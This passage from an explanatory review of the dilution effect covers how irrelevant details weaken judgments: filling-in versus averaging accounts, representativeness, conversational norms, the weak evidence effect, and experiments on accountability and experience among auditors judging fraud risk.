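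An earlier report of the work, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, describes a within-participant effect, meaning that the same people judged the evidence both ways, whereas the experiments on grades showed the two versions to different groups. The ice cream results therefore show that individuals gave inconsistent answers to problems with the same solution, which comparisons between groups cannot show.

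Sanborn and colleagues proposed that people who see only one piece of evidence fill in the missing piece in a biased way. This could inflate their judgment. Suppose the customer's cone favours shop A by 2 to 1, so the probability of shop A is 67%, but the ice cream is out of sight. Shop A sells twice as many vanilla ice creams as chocolate ones, and shop B does the reverse.

Since shop A already seems more likely and sells mostly vanilla, a participant might picture the customer with vanilla. Vanilla also favours shop A by 2 to 1. If the participant counts it as evidence, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the probability to 80%. But the participant only inferred the vanilla from the cone, so using it as further evidence for shop A amounts to counting the cone twice.

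Thinking about the missing ice cream would do no harm if the participant considered both possibilities. Given the cone, the chance of vanilla is 5/9 and the chance of chocolate is 4/9. With vanilla, the probability of shop A would be 80%. With chocolate, which favours shop B, it would be 50%. Weighting these by their chances gives

(5/9 × 80%) + (4/9 × 50%) ≈ 67%

which is exactly where the cone alone left it. The overestimate comes from settling on the likelier flavour and forgetting that it was a guess.

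Now suppose that the customer is holding a strawberry ice cream, which both shops sell equally often. The participant no longer has to fill in missing information and can correctly judge the probability to be 67%. Learning the flavor has corrected the overestimate of 80% for the cone alone, although the drop of 13 percentage points looks like a loss caused by irrelevant information.

Averaging could produce a similar pattern if people began by overrating the cone. They might treat it as evidence of 4 to 1, average in the strawberry and end up near 2 to 1 by luck. The ice cream experiments could separate the two explanations because some participants saw shops in which every ice cream and cone was informative, while others saw shops in which one type of item was always neutral. If the missing item must be neutral, participants have no misleading guess to make, so filling in should not inflate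 their judgment. The averaging formula does not include items the customer might have been holding, so by itself it predicts no such difference. Sanborn and colleagues report that filling in explained their results best.

The response scale is not a sufficient explanation either. Answers could go up to about 10 to 1, while the correct answers were often only 2 or 3 to 1, so people had more room to err upward than downward and might overestimate weak evidence in general. But the correct answer was the same with and without the neutral item, so a general tendency to answer too high should have affected both judgments.

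This result weakens the usual argument that dilution is an error. If people overrate a fact when they see it alone, removing irrelevant details from a description could make their judgments worse. People are still inconsistent, since they answer two equivalent questions differently, but the mistake is in their judgment of the fact alone, which the usual argument treats as correct.

It is less clear that filling in explains the experiments on grades. Someone who learns only that a student studies three hours a week may well picture a lazy person who misses lectures and hands in work late, and so predict too low a grade. A few ordinary facts might prevent this. But a strawberry ice cream takes the place of the vanilla one a participant might otherwise imagine, whereas learning about a student's house plants doesn't stop anyone from imagining missed lectures. The explanation works for the student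 only if irrelevant facts make people guess less in general, and the ice cream experiments did not test that.

### Why the beads point the other way

The bead experiment does not fit this account. Participants' judgments from the two white beads alone were already too weak, so the neutral beads moved those judgments further from the truth.

Participants also had little missing information to fill in, because a bead's only relevant feature was its colour, which they could see. They might have imagined that the next beads would also be white, but counting those imagined beads as evidence would have made their judgments stronger, not weaker.

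The evidence in the two tasks differed in strength, which may help explain why people erred in opposite directions. Two white beads favoured one box by 5.4 to 1, while an informative ice cream or cone favoured a shop by only 2 or 3 to 1. People might overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. One task also asked for a percentage and the other for a ratio. Neither difference explains why a neutral pair of beads would lower a judgment that was already too low. Averaging still explains that drop better than filling in does.

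The face experiment supports the same conclusion because it measured accuracy as well as confidence. A student who sees half a face that looks like Jones might imagine that the other half does too. This could make the student more confident, but the answer would still be Jones. Filling in therefore cannot explain why students chose correctly more often from a strong half alone than from a split face with a weak half added. The weak half seems to have made their choices worse, although the loss was small and the finding is still tentative.

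These experiments therefore provide evidence for two causes of the same gap. People can underuse strong evidence when something weaker accompanies it, and they can overuse a fact when they have nothing else to go on. Both could affect the same judgment. If the correct probability were 75%, a reader might say 80% after seeing the fact alone and 70% after seeing it with irrelevant details. An experimenter who did not know the correct answer would see 10 points of dilution, but only the drop from 75% to 70% would be a loss of justified confidence.

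## Do irrelevant details change the picture of the case, or what the speaker seems to mean?

One explanation for why house plants affect a prediction of a student's grades is that they change the reader's picture of the student. Another is that the reader assumes the plants must matter because someone chose to mention them. Averaging and filling in describe how people combine evidence, but neither explains why the plants should affect the prediction at all.

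### Resemblance to a typical failing student

People often judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles their idea of that category, a habit psychologists call representativeness. For example, they might predict low grades for a student who resembles their idea of a failing student.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a formula for resemblance. It treats each object as a set of features:

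S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

S(a,b) is the similarity of a to b. A∩B is the set of features they share, A−B the features that only a has, and B−A the features that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. Tversky illustrates this with block letters, treating each line as a feature. E is more like F than like I because it shares more lines with F.

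Suppose a reader pictures the typical failing student as someone who studies little, misses lectures, hands in work late and wears hooded sweatshirts. Each feature counts as 1, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5.

| What the reader knows about the student | Shared features | Only the student has | Only the typical failing student has | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies three hours a week | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
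| The same, plus keeps plants and plays tennis | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 |
| The same study hours, plus wears hooded sweatshirts | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

The details about plants and tennis lower the score only because the reader's picture of a typical failing student doesn't include them. They don't contradict the idea that the student is lazy.

The sweatshirts have the opposite effect, though they can be just as irrelevant. If 60% of both low-grade and high-grade students wear them, the likelihood ratio is 1, but they still make the student look more like the reader's idea of a typical failing student. That resemblance depends only on how common sweatshirts seem among failing students, while the likelihood ratio also takes into account how common they are among students with high grades.

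This explanation has a gap, because a reader could also compare the student with a typical top student. The details about plants and tennis would lower both similarity scores by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The formula therefore produces dilution only if people compare the student with a single type, or if they take a poor fit as a sign that they can't tell. Tversky also gives a version that divides the shared features by a weighted total of all the features. This version produces dilution even when people compare the student with both types. With the same numbers, the student's similarity to the failing type falls from 0.40 to 0.29, while similarity to a top student who shares none of the student's features stays at 0.

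### Typical and untypical details

In Peters and Rothbart's two experiments, the effect of an irrelevant detail depended on how typical it was of the category, as expected from the table. So an experimenter can't show that a detail is harmless by asking people whether it is relevant. People might correctly say that neither the plants nor the sweatshirts help predict grades, yet the two details could still move their predictions in opposite directions.

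The early researchers proposed representativeness as an explanation but did not measure it. Fein and Hilton measured it in an experiment on voting. Participants first said how likely they were to vote for an unnamed candidate of each party, averaging about 80% for their own party's candidate. They then read about a candidate, Bill H., and answered again. Some read a plainly irrelevant passage, such as one about his brother Jeff, his sister Linda and his dog Boomer. Others read something that seemed more revealing, such as how he and his siblings sent their parents on a Caribbean cruise for their 50th wedding anniversary.

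People's voting intentions differed from their first answers by an average of 9.3 percentage points after the plainly irrelevant passages and 15.2 points after the more revealing ones. The revealing passages also made Bill seem less typical of his party, with an average rating of 5.55 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.09. People who found him less typical tended to change their voting intentions more.

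That last correlation was modest, at −0.32, so differences in typicality account for about a tenth of the variation in how far people moved. Participants also rated typicality after saying how they would vote, so someone who had just turned against their own party's candidate might have described him as untypical to justify the change.

Representativeness also explains Shanteau's bead results poorly. A sample of two white beads is 100% white, which doesn't closely resemble a box that is 70% white. Adding two neutral pairs made the sample 67% white, almost the same as the box. If people had judged by resemblance to the mostly white box, they should have become more confident, but they became less confident. Resemblance explains judgments about people, where readers have a type in mind, better than it explains dilution in general.

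### Why did someone mention the plants?

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to say only what is relevant. If a friend describes a student's poor study habits and then mentions the student's house plants, we look for a connection, and might take the plants as a sign that the student is conscientious after all.

This can be a sensible inference. The likelihood ratio of a fact may differ from that of someone choosing to mention it. Suppose a tutor has described a student's three hours of study and has room for one more remark. The tutor will mention the plants 40% of the time if the student is doing well, but only 20% of the time if the student is failing, because there will usually be something more serious to report. Both kinds of student are equally likely to have plants, but the remark about them has a likelihood ratio of 20/40, or 0.5. It lowers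 the odds of low grades from 5:1 to 2.5:1, and the probability from 83% to 71%.

In an experiment, the researcher deliberately picks useless details. Participants don't know this and may treat the researcher like the tutor. If so, they are misjudging the researcher more than the evidence.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, had participants read positive or negative information about a product. Adding irrelevant information weakened the effect of both. The researchers told half the participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant, which cast doubt on the norm of relevance. Dilution did not occur in this group. Igou and Bless concluded that conversational norms partly cause dilution.

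However, a warning like this removes the reason to assume that every detail matters, and it also prompts people to look for useless details and set them aside. This second effect could reduce dilution, whatever caused the dilution.

Irrelevant information has also affected judgments in experiments where the norm should have had little influence. Fein and Hilton told participants that some facts about candidates are irrelevant, that observers had written down even trivial things, and that the passages were drawn at random from those notes. The more revealing passages still changed people's voting intentions. Because every participant received these instructions, the experiment can't show whether the effect would have been larger without them.

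In *Fooling Yourself*, 379 people saw clues that arrived at random, with probabilities that the researchers had announced. For one group, the clues were balls from one of two urns, and a white ball was equally likely to come from either. About 22% of this group gave answers that best fitted a rule of returning to a probability of 0.5 after each white ball. The figure was 37% when the neutral clues were part of a story about a theft. Neutral information can therefore mislead people even when no speaker has chosen it, although habits from ordinary conversation might explain why the story misled more of them.

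### Does it help to know that a fact is useless?

If people use irrelevant details because they assume the details matter, they should stop once they recognise that the details don't. Under the representativeness account, the details should still affect their judgments, because a reader who knows that the plants are irrelevant would still picture a student with plants.

In Meyvis and Janiszewski's *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits* (2002), irrelevant information weakened consumers' belief that a product would provide a particular benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. The early experiments on grades had not asked the same people both to predict grades and to say whether the information was relevant.

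In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) compared two remedies for dilution in three experiments with 259 people in total. Telling participants to separate the useful facts from the useless ones did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the useless facts before judging the case. Kemmelmeier concluded that dilution comes from how people perceive a case rather than from conversational norms.

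The result is hard to reconcile with Igou and Bless's. An instruction to sort the facts implies that some of them are useless, much as their warning did, but only the warning eliminated the dilution effect. The materials or the wording may explain the difference, or one of the results may be a fluke.

In 2007 the two sides debated the question in the journal that had published Igou and Bless's experiment. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at most weak support for their explanation. A new experiment with 224 people provided no support. Kemmelmeier also pooled the available studies and concluded that dilution did not depend on conversational norms.

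The new experiment found dilution only in people with a high need for structure, meaning they like order and dislike ambiguity. Kemmelmeier took this as evidence that the effect comes from the way people form impressions of others. But this subgroup of the 224 participants was fairly small, so the result needs to be replicated before we can be very confident in it.

Igou replied in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defending the original experiment and arguing that need for structure had limits as an explanation. Kemmelmeier rejected the objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007) but agreed that it was still unclear how dilution depends on people's motivation to think carefully.

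Kemmelmeier has the stronger case, with more experiments and a wider range of evidence. But Igou and Bless claimed only that norms were part of the cause, and a warning could reduce dilution even if norms did little to cause it. Kemmelmeier's first 2007 paper also discusses how norms might help eliminate the error.

### Reliable and unreliable witnesses

Having somebody else supply the irrelevant details is one way to weaken the experimenter's influence. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) did this in *The dilution effect*, using a simplified version of a real court case in Paris. A man called Siem was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. Participants estimated the probability that he had committed the assault, read further evidence, then estimated it again. The diagnostic evidence was that Siem had quarrelled with the victim about drugs and repeatedly threatened him, and the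 irrelevant evidence was that Siem took long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes.

The analysis of the first study included 185 participants. When the evidence had no named source, the threats raised the average estimate by 9.3 percentage points alone and by 4.8 with the irrelevant details. In the other two groups, a respected social worker reported the threats, and her testimony alone raised the estimate by 7.4 points. When a second witness, a drug user with a serious personality disorder, added the details about strides and clothes, the estimate ended 1.4 points below where it had started. Across both versions, the irrelevant details significantly reduced the change in the estimate.

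Madsen and colleagues took this as evidence against a conversational explanation. The design weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Participants knew they were reading a shortened summary, so they could still assume that whoever shortened it had kept the strides and clothes for a reason. Jurors also expect lawyers to call witnesses who have something to contribute.

In the second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a juror would be, first by the threats alone and then with the irrelevant statement added. For half of them, the social worker reported the threats and the drug user made the irrelevant statement. For the other half, the witnesses swapped roles.

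| Who reported the threats | Who added the irrelevant details | Before any testimony | Threats only | Threats and irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker | Drug user | 57.4 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Drug user | Social worker | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.6 |

The irrelevant details lowered the estimate by 7.8 points when they came from the drug user but made no significant difference when they came from the social worker. Madsen and colleagues concluded that irrelevant details dilute judgments more when they come from unreliable sources than from reliable ones.

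The two rows also differ in who reported the threats. When the social worker supplied the irrelevant details, the drug user had reported the threats. Her testimony had already made guilt seem less likely, so there was no rise in suspicion for the details to dilute. To isolate the effect of the second witness, the researchers would have needed the same reliable person to report the threats in both conditions.

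Participants' comments suggest why an unreliable witness might do harm. One thought the prosecution would lose credibility by calling a witness whose testimony had no substance. Another said that the second statement proved nothing but took away from the first witness. Both drew a conclusion about the prosecution's case from its choice of witness. That is a conversational inference, though less charitable than assuming that everything a speaker mentions must be relevant.

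### When a weak argument lowers belief

The drug user's report of the threats lowered the estimate of guilt from 64% to 56%, although the report was incriminating. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, in which an argument that mildly supports a claim makes people believe the claim less. The effect resembles the case of the bank robbery with two witnesses.

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman studied the effect in 2011 using questions about public policy, such as whether a measure would achieve its aim. They suggest that a weak reason for expecting success can draw people's attention away from better ones. This could happen no matter who supplied the reason, or even if people came across it themselves.

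Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, proposed that the speaker matters. A prosecutor wants a conviction and will presumably use the best evidence available. If the best is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror can infer that nothing stronger exists. Their model applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

P(state | statement) ∝ P(speaker makes the statement | state, goal) × P(state)

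The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The state is whatever the listener wants to know, such as whether the defendant is guilty, and the goal is what the speaker wants the listener to believe. The reasoning is the same as in the tutor example, except that the speaker is now trying to persuade.

They tested the model with a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant earned a reward if a judge decided the average length was above 5 inches, and a rival earned one if the judge decided it was below. Each contestant could see all the sticks and show the judge one. The judge knew what each contestant wanted.

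Suppose that the contestant who wants a long average shows a 6-inch stick, and that lengths are whole numbers of inches, all equally likely. If the contestant picked the stick at random, the chance that the average is above 5 inches is about 54%, so the stick is weak evidence for a long average. But if the contestant showed the longest stick, none of the others can be longer than 6 inches. The chance is then only about 3%, so the same stick is strong evidence against a long average.

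The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they expected each contestant to show. They then acted as the judge, using a scale from 0 to 100 on which 50 was neutral. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average rating was 34.7, so the evidence had backfired. The average among the other participants was 50.1.

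Knowing that a speaker is biased was not enough to make weak evidence backfire. Everyone in the game knew the contestants' motives, but weak evidence backfired only among people who expected a biased speaker to lead with the best evidence. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the people who held them may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking.

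Alternatively, people may hold arguments to a minimum standard, regardless of the speaker, and count anything below it as evidence against the claim. This would explain why weak arguments backfire, but not why the backfiring would depend on what people expect of the contestant. The model that used those expectations fitted the judgments best, though its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

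### Readers who distrust the writer

These explanations give different predictions for a reader who distrusts the writer of a report. Suppose a builder who wants to sell a house writes a report on it. The report has a brief mention of a cracked beam, followed by two pages on the new paint and door handles. The buyer has to decide whether the house is safe.

If people judge by resemblance, distrusting the builder does little to protect the buyer. A freshly painted house looks less like a dangerous one whatever the builder's motives, as long as the buyer believes the paint is new. Kemmelmeier's 2004 experiments suggest that recognising the paint as irrelevant might not help either, unless the buyer crosses out the mention of it. Judging by resemblance should also make the buyer more worried if the report mentions old wallpaper and creaking stairs, which are harmless but fit the picture of a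 dangerous house.

An explanation based on conversational norms leads to a different prediction. A trusting buyer assumes that the paint is in the report for a reason, and may take it as a sign that somebody has looked after the house. A suspicious buyer does not make that assumption, so distrust should have the same effect as Igou and Bless's warning, and the beam should keep most or all of its weight in the judgment.

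The reasoning in the stick game implies that two pages about paint should make the buyer more worried than if the report had mentioned only the beam. If an engineer had approved the beam, a builder who wanted to sell would surely have said so, and writing about paint instead suggests that no engineer did. This inference depends on the buyer believing that the builder would give the best reassurance available and that better reassurance than paint could exist. A buyer who thinks that builders always write at length about paint can't conclude anything from it.

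In the Paris case, the distrusted witness weakened the incriminating evidence because both witnesses supported the prosecution. The builder, by contrast, has admitted something against their own interest, so doubts about the builder's motives make the admission more convincing. But a buyer who doubts the builder's ability to tell a serious crack from a harmless one may give the beam less weight, just as participants discounted threats reported by a witness with paranoid delusions.

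More than one of these processes could affect the same buyer. The paint could make the house look safer, while its prominence in the report made the builder look evasive. If these effects cancelled out, the buyer would be about as worried as the beam alone would have made them. An experiment that measured only the final judgment would miss both effects and find no dilution.

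## Do experience and accountability protect auditors and other judges?

In most dilution experiments, people give opinions that nobody will question. But auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate, have training and experience, and their superiors review their conclusions. Any of these might protect them from dilution.

Accountability had helped in Philip Tetlock's earlier experiments, where people who expected to justify their views remembered evidence better, relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. But Tetlock and Boettger suspected that it would not help with dilution. Accountability makes people try to use more of the evidence, which is a mistake when most of it is useless.

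### Students who expected an interview

The 160 students in their experiment predicted Robert's grades and whether a psychotherapy patient called David was a child abuser. Before seeing any evidence, half learned that a researcher would interview them afterwards about how they had formed their impressions, and they signed a form allowing a recording. The researchers promised the other half that nobody, including the experimenter, could trace their answers.

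Some students read only the diagnostic evidence. Others also read irrelevant details, more evidence pointing the same way, or evidence pointing the opposite way. The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and the middle answer, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David.

| What students read | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
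|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic evidence alone | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Plus evidence pointing the opposite way | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant details reduced the distance by 82% in both tasks among accountable students, and by 45% for grades and 38% for abuse among the other students. Accountable students who read about Robert's tennis and cheerfulness made judgments almost as close to the middle as those who read facts that contradicted his study habits.

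Accountable students who saw only the diagnostic evidence made predictions that were, if anything, slightly further from the middle than the others'. When they had several reasons to make an extreme prediction about David, they made a clearly more extreme one. These results count against the simpler explanation that people who have to defend an answer choose a safe one near the middle, because accountability should then have moved predictions toward the middle whatever the students read.

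Students wrote down their thoughts before predicting Robert's grades, and the accountable ones worked hard to find meaning in the trivia. One decided that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months because he was emotionally unstable, and so would probably get poor grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. A third thought that occasional sport meant he had plenty of energy, which would help his grades. Two coders rated the complexity of these notes on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description included irrelevant details, the accountable students averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. When it gave only the hours of study, the two groups scored almost the same.

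These interpretations explain only part of the result. After Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for the complexity of the notes, the extra dilution among accountable students was smaller but still statistically significant for grades, and it narrowly missed significance for abuse. The interpretations would also shift predictions in different directions. Someone who thinks Robert is unstable should predict even worse grades for him if he studies only three hours a week. Such guesses would spread the predictions out but not necessarily bring the average close to the middle.

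Averaging doesn't seem to be enough either. Suppose that each of the four irrelevant details suggests an average student and has a weight of w, and that the hours of study and the reader's starting view have a combined weight of W. Anderson's formula then gives

distance with details / distance without details = W / (W + 4w)

For the accountable students, the ratio for grades is 0.11/0.62, or about 0.18, so w is about 1.2 times W. Each trivial detail would have to count for more than the hours of study and the starting view combined. For the other students, w is about 0.2 times W, which is much easier to believe.

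Some accountable students may have given up on making sense of the jumbled facts and chosen the recommended answer of 3.0 because it seemed easiest to defend in an interview. The results rule out a general preference for safe answers, but not one that appears only when the evidence is confusing.

The size of this extra dilution is also uncertain because each average in the table comes from only 20 students. Accountability increased the loss from irrelevant details by 0.25 of a grade point. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.47, so the true increase could be negligible or almost twice the estimate. The abuse task gave a similar result with a similarly wide margin, but the same 160 students did both tasks, so it is not an independent replication. The basic effect on grades did not appear in a much larger study, so the finding that accountability magnifies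 it needs a larger test.

### Auditors judging the risk of fraud

Much of the material in an auditor's files is irrelevant to any one question. Payroll records, for example, are essential for checking wages but of little use for judging whether customers owe the company the amounts recorded in its books. *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (Hackenbrack, 1992) tested whether such material affects auditors' judgments. Auditors read papers about a fictitious client and judged how much its exposure to fraud had changed. When the papers mixed relevant and irrelevant information, the auditors reported a smaller change than their ratings of the relevant facts alone implied.

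Hackenbrack had to convert ratings from one scale to another for this comparison, so part of the gap could come from how auditors used the two scales. That would not easily explain why it mattered whether the irrelevant information was good news about the client, bad news or neutral. According to *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017), both good and bad news produced more dilution than neutral information when the relevant facts pointed to a higher risk of fraud. When the relevant facts pointed to a lower risk, the type of information made no difference.

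Irrelevant bad news about a client made auditors less suspicious, which suggests they were not just forming a good or bad impression of the client, since that should have made them more suspicious. The result fits representativeness, because a striking detail, even an unflattering one, can make a client look less like a typical fraudulent company, whereas a neutral detail is easier to ignore. But the same reasoning should apply when the evidence points to a low risk, and Hackenbrack found no such difference there.

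In *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments* (Hoffman and Patton, 1997), each auditor estimated the likelihood of fraud in six cases on the same scale. Every case included two strong pieces of relevant evidence. The auditors gave lower estimates when a case also contained irrelevant information, and it made no difference whether that information was favourable or unfavourable to the client.

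Some of these auditors learned that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors, while the rest expected to remain anonymous. Both groups showed dilution. The accountable auditors showed no more of it than the others, but they gave higher estimates of fraud risk overall.

Accountability could raise auditors' estimates without reducing dilution. Suppose that irrelevant details lower an accountable auditor's rating of a client from 8 to 7 and an anonymous auditor's from 7 to 6. Both ratings fall by one point, so the dilution is equal. But if their firm investigates every client rated above 6.5, only the accountable auditor's rating will still trigger an investigation. Accountability might therefore prevent some of the harm that dilution causes.

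Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, studied a different judgment, the risk of errors in the amount that customers owe a client. Glover expected accountability to increase dilution among auditors, as it had among the students, but found that it made no significant difference.

### Why accountability might affect auditors differently

Accountability may have raised auditors' estimates because auditors know what their audience wants. In Tetlock's research, people thought in more complex ways when they had to justify themselves to someone whose opinions they didn't know. The students didn't know what the interviewer thought of Robert. But auditors who may face a panel of experienced colleagues know that overlooking a fraud can damage a firm's reputation and lose it a great deal of money. A high estimate is easier to defend than a low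 one, and they can reach it without finding meaning in every detail of the file.

Auditors are also used to accountability, because managers and partners routinely review their work. A promise of anonymity in one experiment may not undo the habits this creates. If it doesn't, the anonymous auditors were in effect accountable too, and both groups might show more dilution than people who never have to explain their judgments. Testing this would require students and auditors to judge the same material.

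The experiments also put different amounts of pressure on people. The students had agreed to a recorded interview, while Hoffman and Patton's auditors knew only that the panel might choose them.

Conversational norms may also matter. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledged that students might have used the trivia because they thought the experimenter expected them to, and preparing for an interview with a researcher could strengthen that belief. Eilifsen and colleagues argue that these norms have less influence on auditors, because sorting relevant from irrelevant evidence is part of their daily work and clients don't select their records to suit a particular question.

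The contrast between students and auditors may also be less sharp than it looks. In *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) studied internal auditors, who examine the organisation that employs them. Accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how large it was, so the earlier null results don't show that accountability never matters to professionals. The level of the person the auditors reported to made no significant difference.

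### Does experience help?

The best evidence that experience protects auditors comes from Shelton's 1999 experiment, *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*. Audit seniors, who typically have a few years of experience, and more experienced managers and partners judged whether a company could stay in business. Each person read one case, with or without irrelevant information. The irrelevant information diluted the seniors' judgments but had no significant effect on those of the managers and partners.

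The managers and partners may have learned from experience to ignore irrelevant information. But firms promote some seniors and lose others, so those who become partners may have been better at it from the start. An experiment that compares ranks at one time can't separate these explanations. If selection is the cause, more time in the job won't remove the dilution in a senior's judgments.

Seniors do not always show dilution either. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, had 140 seniors from the four largest accounting firms assess the risk of fraud at a fictitious textbook publisher. They averaged just over three years in public accounting. Half of them read a case that included irrelevant facts, for example that the publisher had cancelled one of its 11 staff holidays and that its property taxes had fallen. These facts had no significant effect on the ratings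 given by seniors who worked without a decision aid.

Other seniors used a checklist of warning signs, like those firms provide to help staff assess fraud. The irrelevant facts lowered these seniors' average rating by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale. Wood had predicted this, reasoning that a checklist describes a typical fraudulent company. Auditors may then treat anything not on the list as a sign that the client isn't fraudulent, when it might be irrelevant.

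This finding is tentative because the difference in dilution between seniors with and without the checklist was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The averages for the riskier version of the case also suggest a different interpretation.

| Riskier version of the case | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| With the checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 |
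| Without the checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 |

Seniors with and without the checklist gave almost the same rating when the case included irrelevant facts, and differed mainly when it did not. The checklist may have made seniors more alert to the warning signs, an advantage that disappeared when irrelevant facts were added. If so, the checklist did not make the irrelevant facts any more misleading.

Experience did not protect auditors in a more recent experiment. Giordano and Victoravich (2024), in *Not just the facts*, asked 157 internal auditors to assess a risk at a company after reading about its chief information officer, the executive in charge of its computer systems. The auditors considered the risk less severe when the description made the officer sound outgoing rather than introverted. Giordano's (2023) dissertation, *The Effect of Nondiagnostic Information on Internal Auditor Skepticism*,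 which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that this held regardless of the auditors' experience or professional certification.

The introverted description did not lower the auditors' assessments compared with no description. Giordano attributes this to the stereotype that technology executives are introverted rather than outgoing. This explanation matches Peters and Rothbart's finding that irrelevant details dilute a judgment when they make someone less typical of a category.

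An outgoing executive may also be easier to like. In *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, auditors who felt more positive about a client's management thought fraud was less likely, and accountability changed this only among experienced auditors. Liking would lower a risk rating that was already low, whereas dilution should raise it. Giordano adjusted for how warm the officer seemed and still found the effect, which makes liking a less plausible explanation. However, this adjustment depends on how well people can report their impressions.

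Giordano's results may differ from Shelton's because personality seems more relevant to risk than most information in an audit file. Fein and Hilton found more dilution from details that reveal something about a person than from obviously useless ones. A partner who has learned to ignore payroll records when judging a company's debts might not think to ignore an executive's charm.

Knowledge of the subject may also matter more than years in the job, since a director can have decades of business experience and still not know which accounting entries are warning signs. In *Dilution in director risk assessments* (2014), an experiment with company directors, those who picked out more irrelevant factors made more diluted assessments of fraud risk. Directors with more technical knowledge picked out more of the relevant factors and gave them more weight.

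### Time pressure, workload and guidance

In Glover's study, auditors judged eight short cases that contained only relevant evidence, then a long case that mixed the evidence from one of the short cases with irrelevant material. Their ratings moved toward the middle of the scale in the long case. Time pressure reduced this shift but did not eliminate it.

Perry adapted these materials almost two decades later, dividing the long case into three and asking everyone to work quickly. The irrelevant material included information about the clients' stock, payroll and unpaid bills. Participants rated the risk of error from 1 to 9, and the average ratings moved toward the middle of the scale for all three clients.

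| Client | Relevant evidence only | With irrelevant material |
|---|---|---|
| Adgrow (high risk) | 6.23 | 5.69 |
| KwikFoods (high risk) | 6.09 | 5.87 |
| Medley (low risk) | 2.07 | 2.96 |

The drop for KwikFoods was small and would not be significant in a two-tailed test. The other two changes are too large to be chance, but the order of the cases could also explain them. Glover's and Perry's participants rated each short case as part of a set with different levels of risk, and rated the long case later. Adgrow's short case was the riskiest of four about that client, so it may have seemed especially alarming next to the others. That contrast would have faded by the time participants reached the long case. Ruling this out would require some participants to rate the same short case again, without the irrelevant material. Shelton and Wood avoided the problem by giving each person a single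 case.

Perry also varied the workload. Some participants rated the short cases for all three clients before seeing any long case, while others began with just one client. The busier group's ratings changed more between the short and long cases for KwikFoods and Medley, but not for Adgrow. This doesn't show that a heavy workload increases dilution, because Perry counted changes in either direction, including ratings that became more extreme. The busier group also worked through more cases between their two ratings of a client, which could make anyone's answers less consistent.

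Guidance did not clearly help either. About half the participants received a page of standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, on how to audit the amounts customers owe. Perry expected this to remind them which evidence mattered. Their ratings changed slightly less than the other group's for two clients and slightly more for the third, and none of these differences was significant. The guidance might still have a modest benefit that was too small to detect with 149 people.

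These results are also a poor guide to practising auditors. Most participants were licensed accountants, but only 28% were working as auditors when they took part. Many of the others may have lacked the habits that Shelton's managers and partners relied on.

### From experiments to real audits

All these experiments used fictitious clients and short tasks. Wood's took about 25 minutes, whereas assessing a real client can take hours spread over several days. In *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, Waller and Zimbelman (2003) extended dilution research from the laboratory to the field by using existing records.

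Field data can be used to address the objection that professionals take more care with real clients. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody can repeat a real audit without the irrelevant papers. For example, large, complicated companies may produce both thicker files and more moderate ratings, even if the extra pages don't affect the auditors.

It is also harder to say what is irrelevant in a real audit than in an experiment about house plants. When Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 facts related to fraud, the managers did not always agree. Wood asked nine partners and managers to rate possible irrelevant facts, and dropped one about a job rotation programme because, on average, they thought it lowered the risk of fraud. Their view was reasonable, since moving people between jobs can make a fraud harder to hide. Some apparent dilution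 in real audits could therefore be a reasonable response to facts that a researcher has wrongly labelled irrelevant.

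## Can an interested party lower concern by disclosing more true facts?

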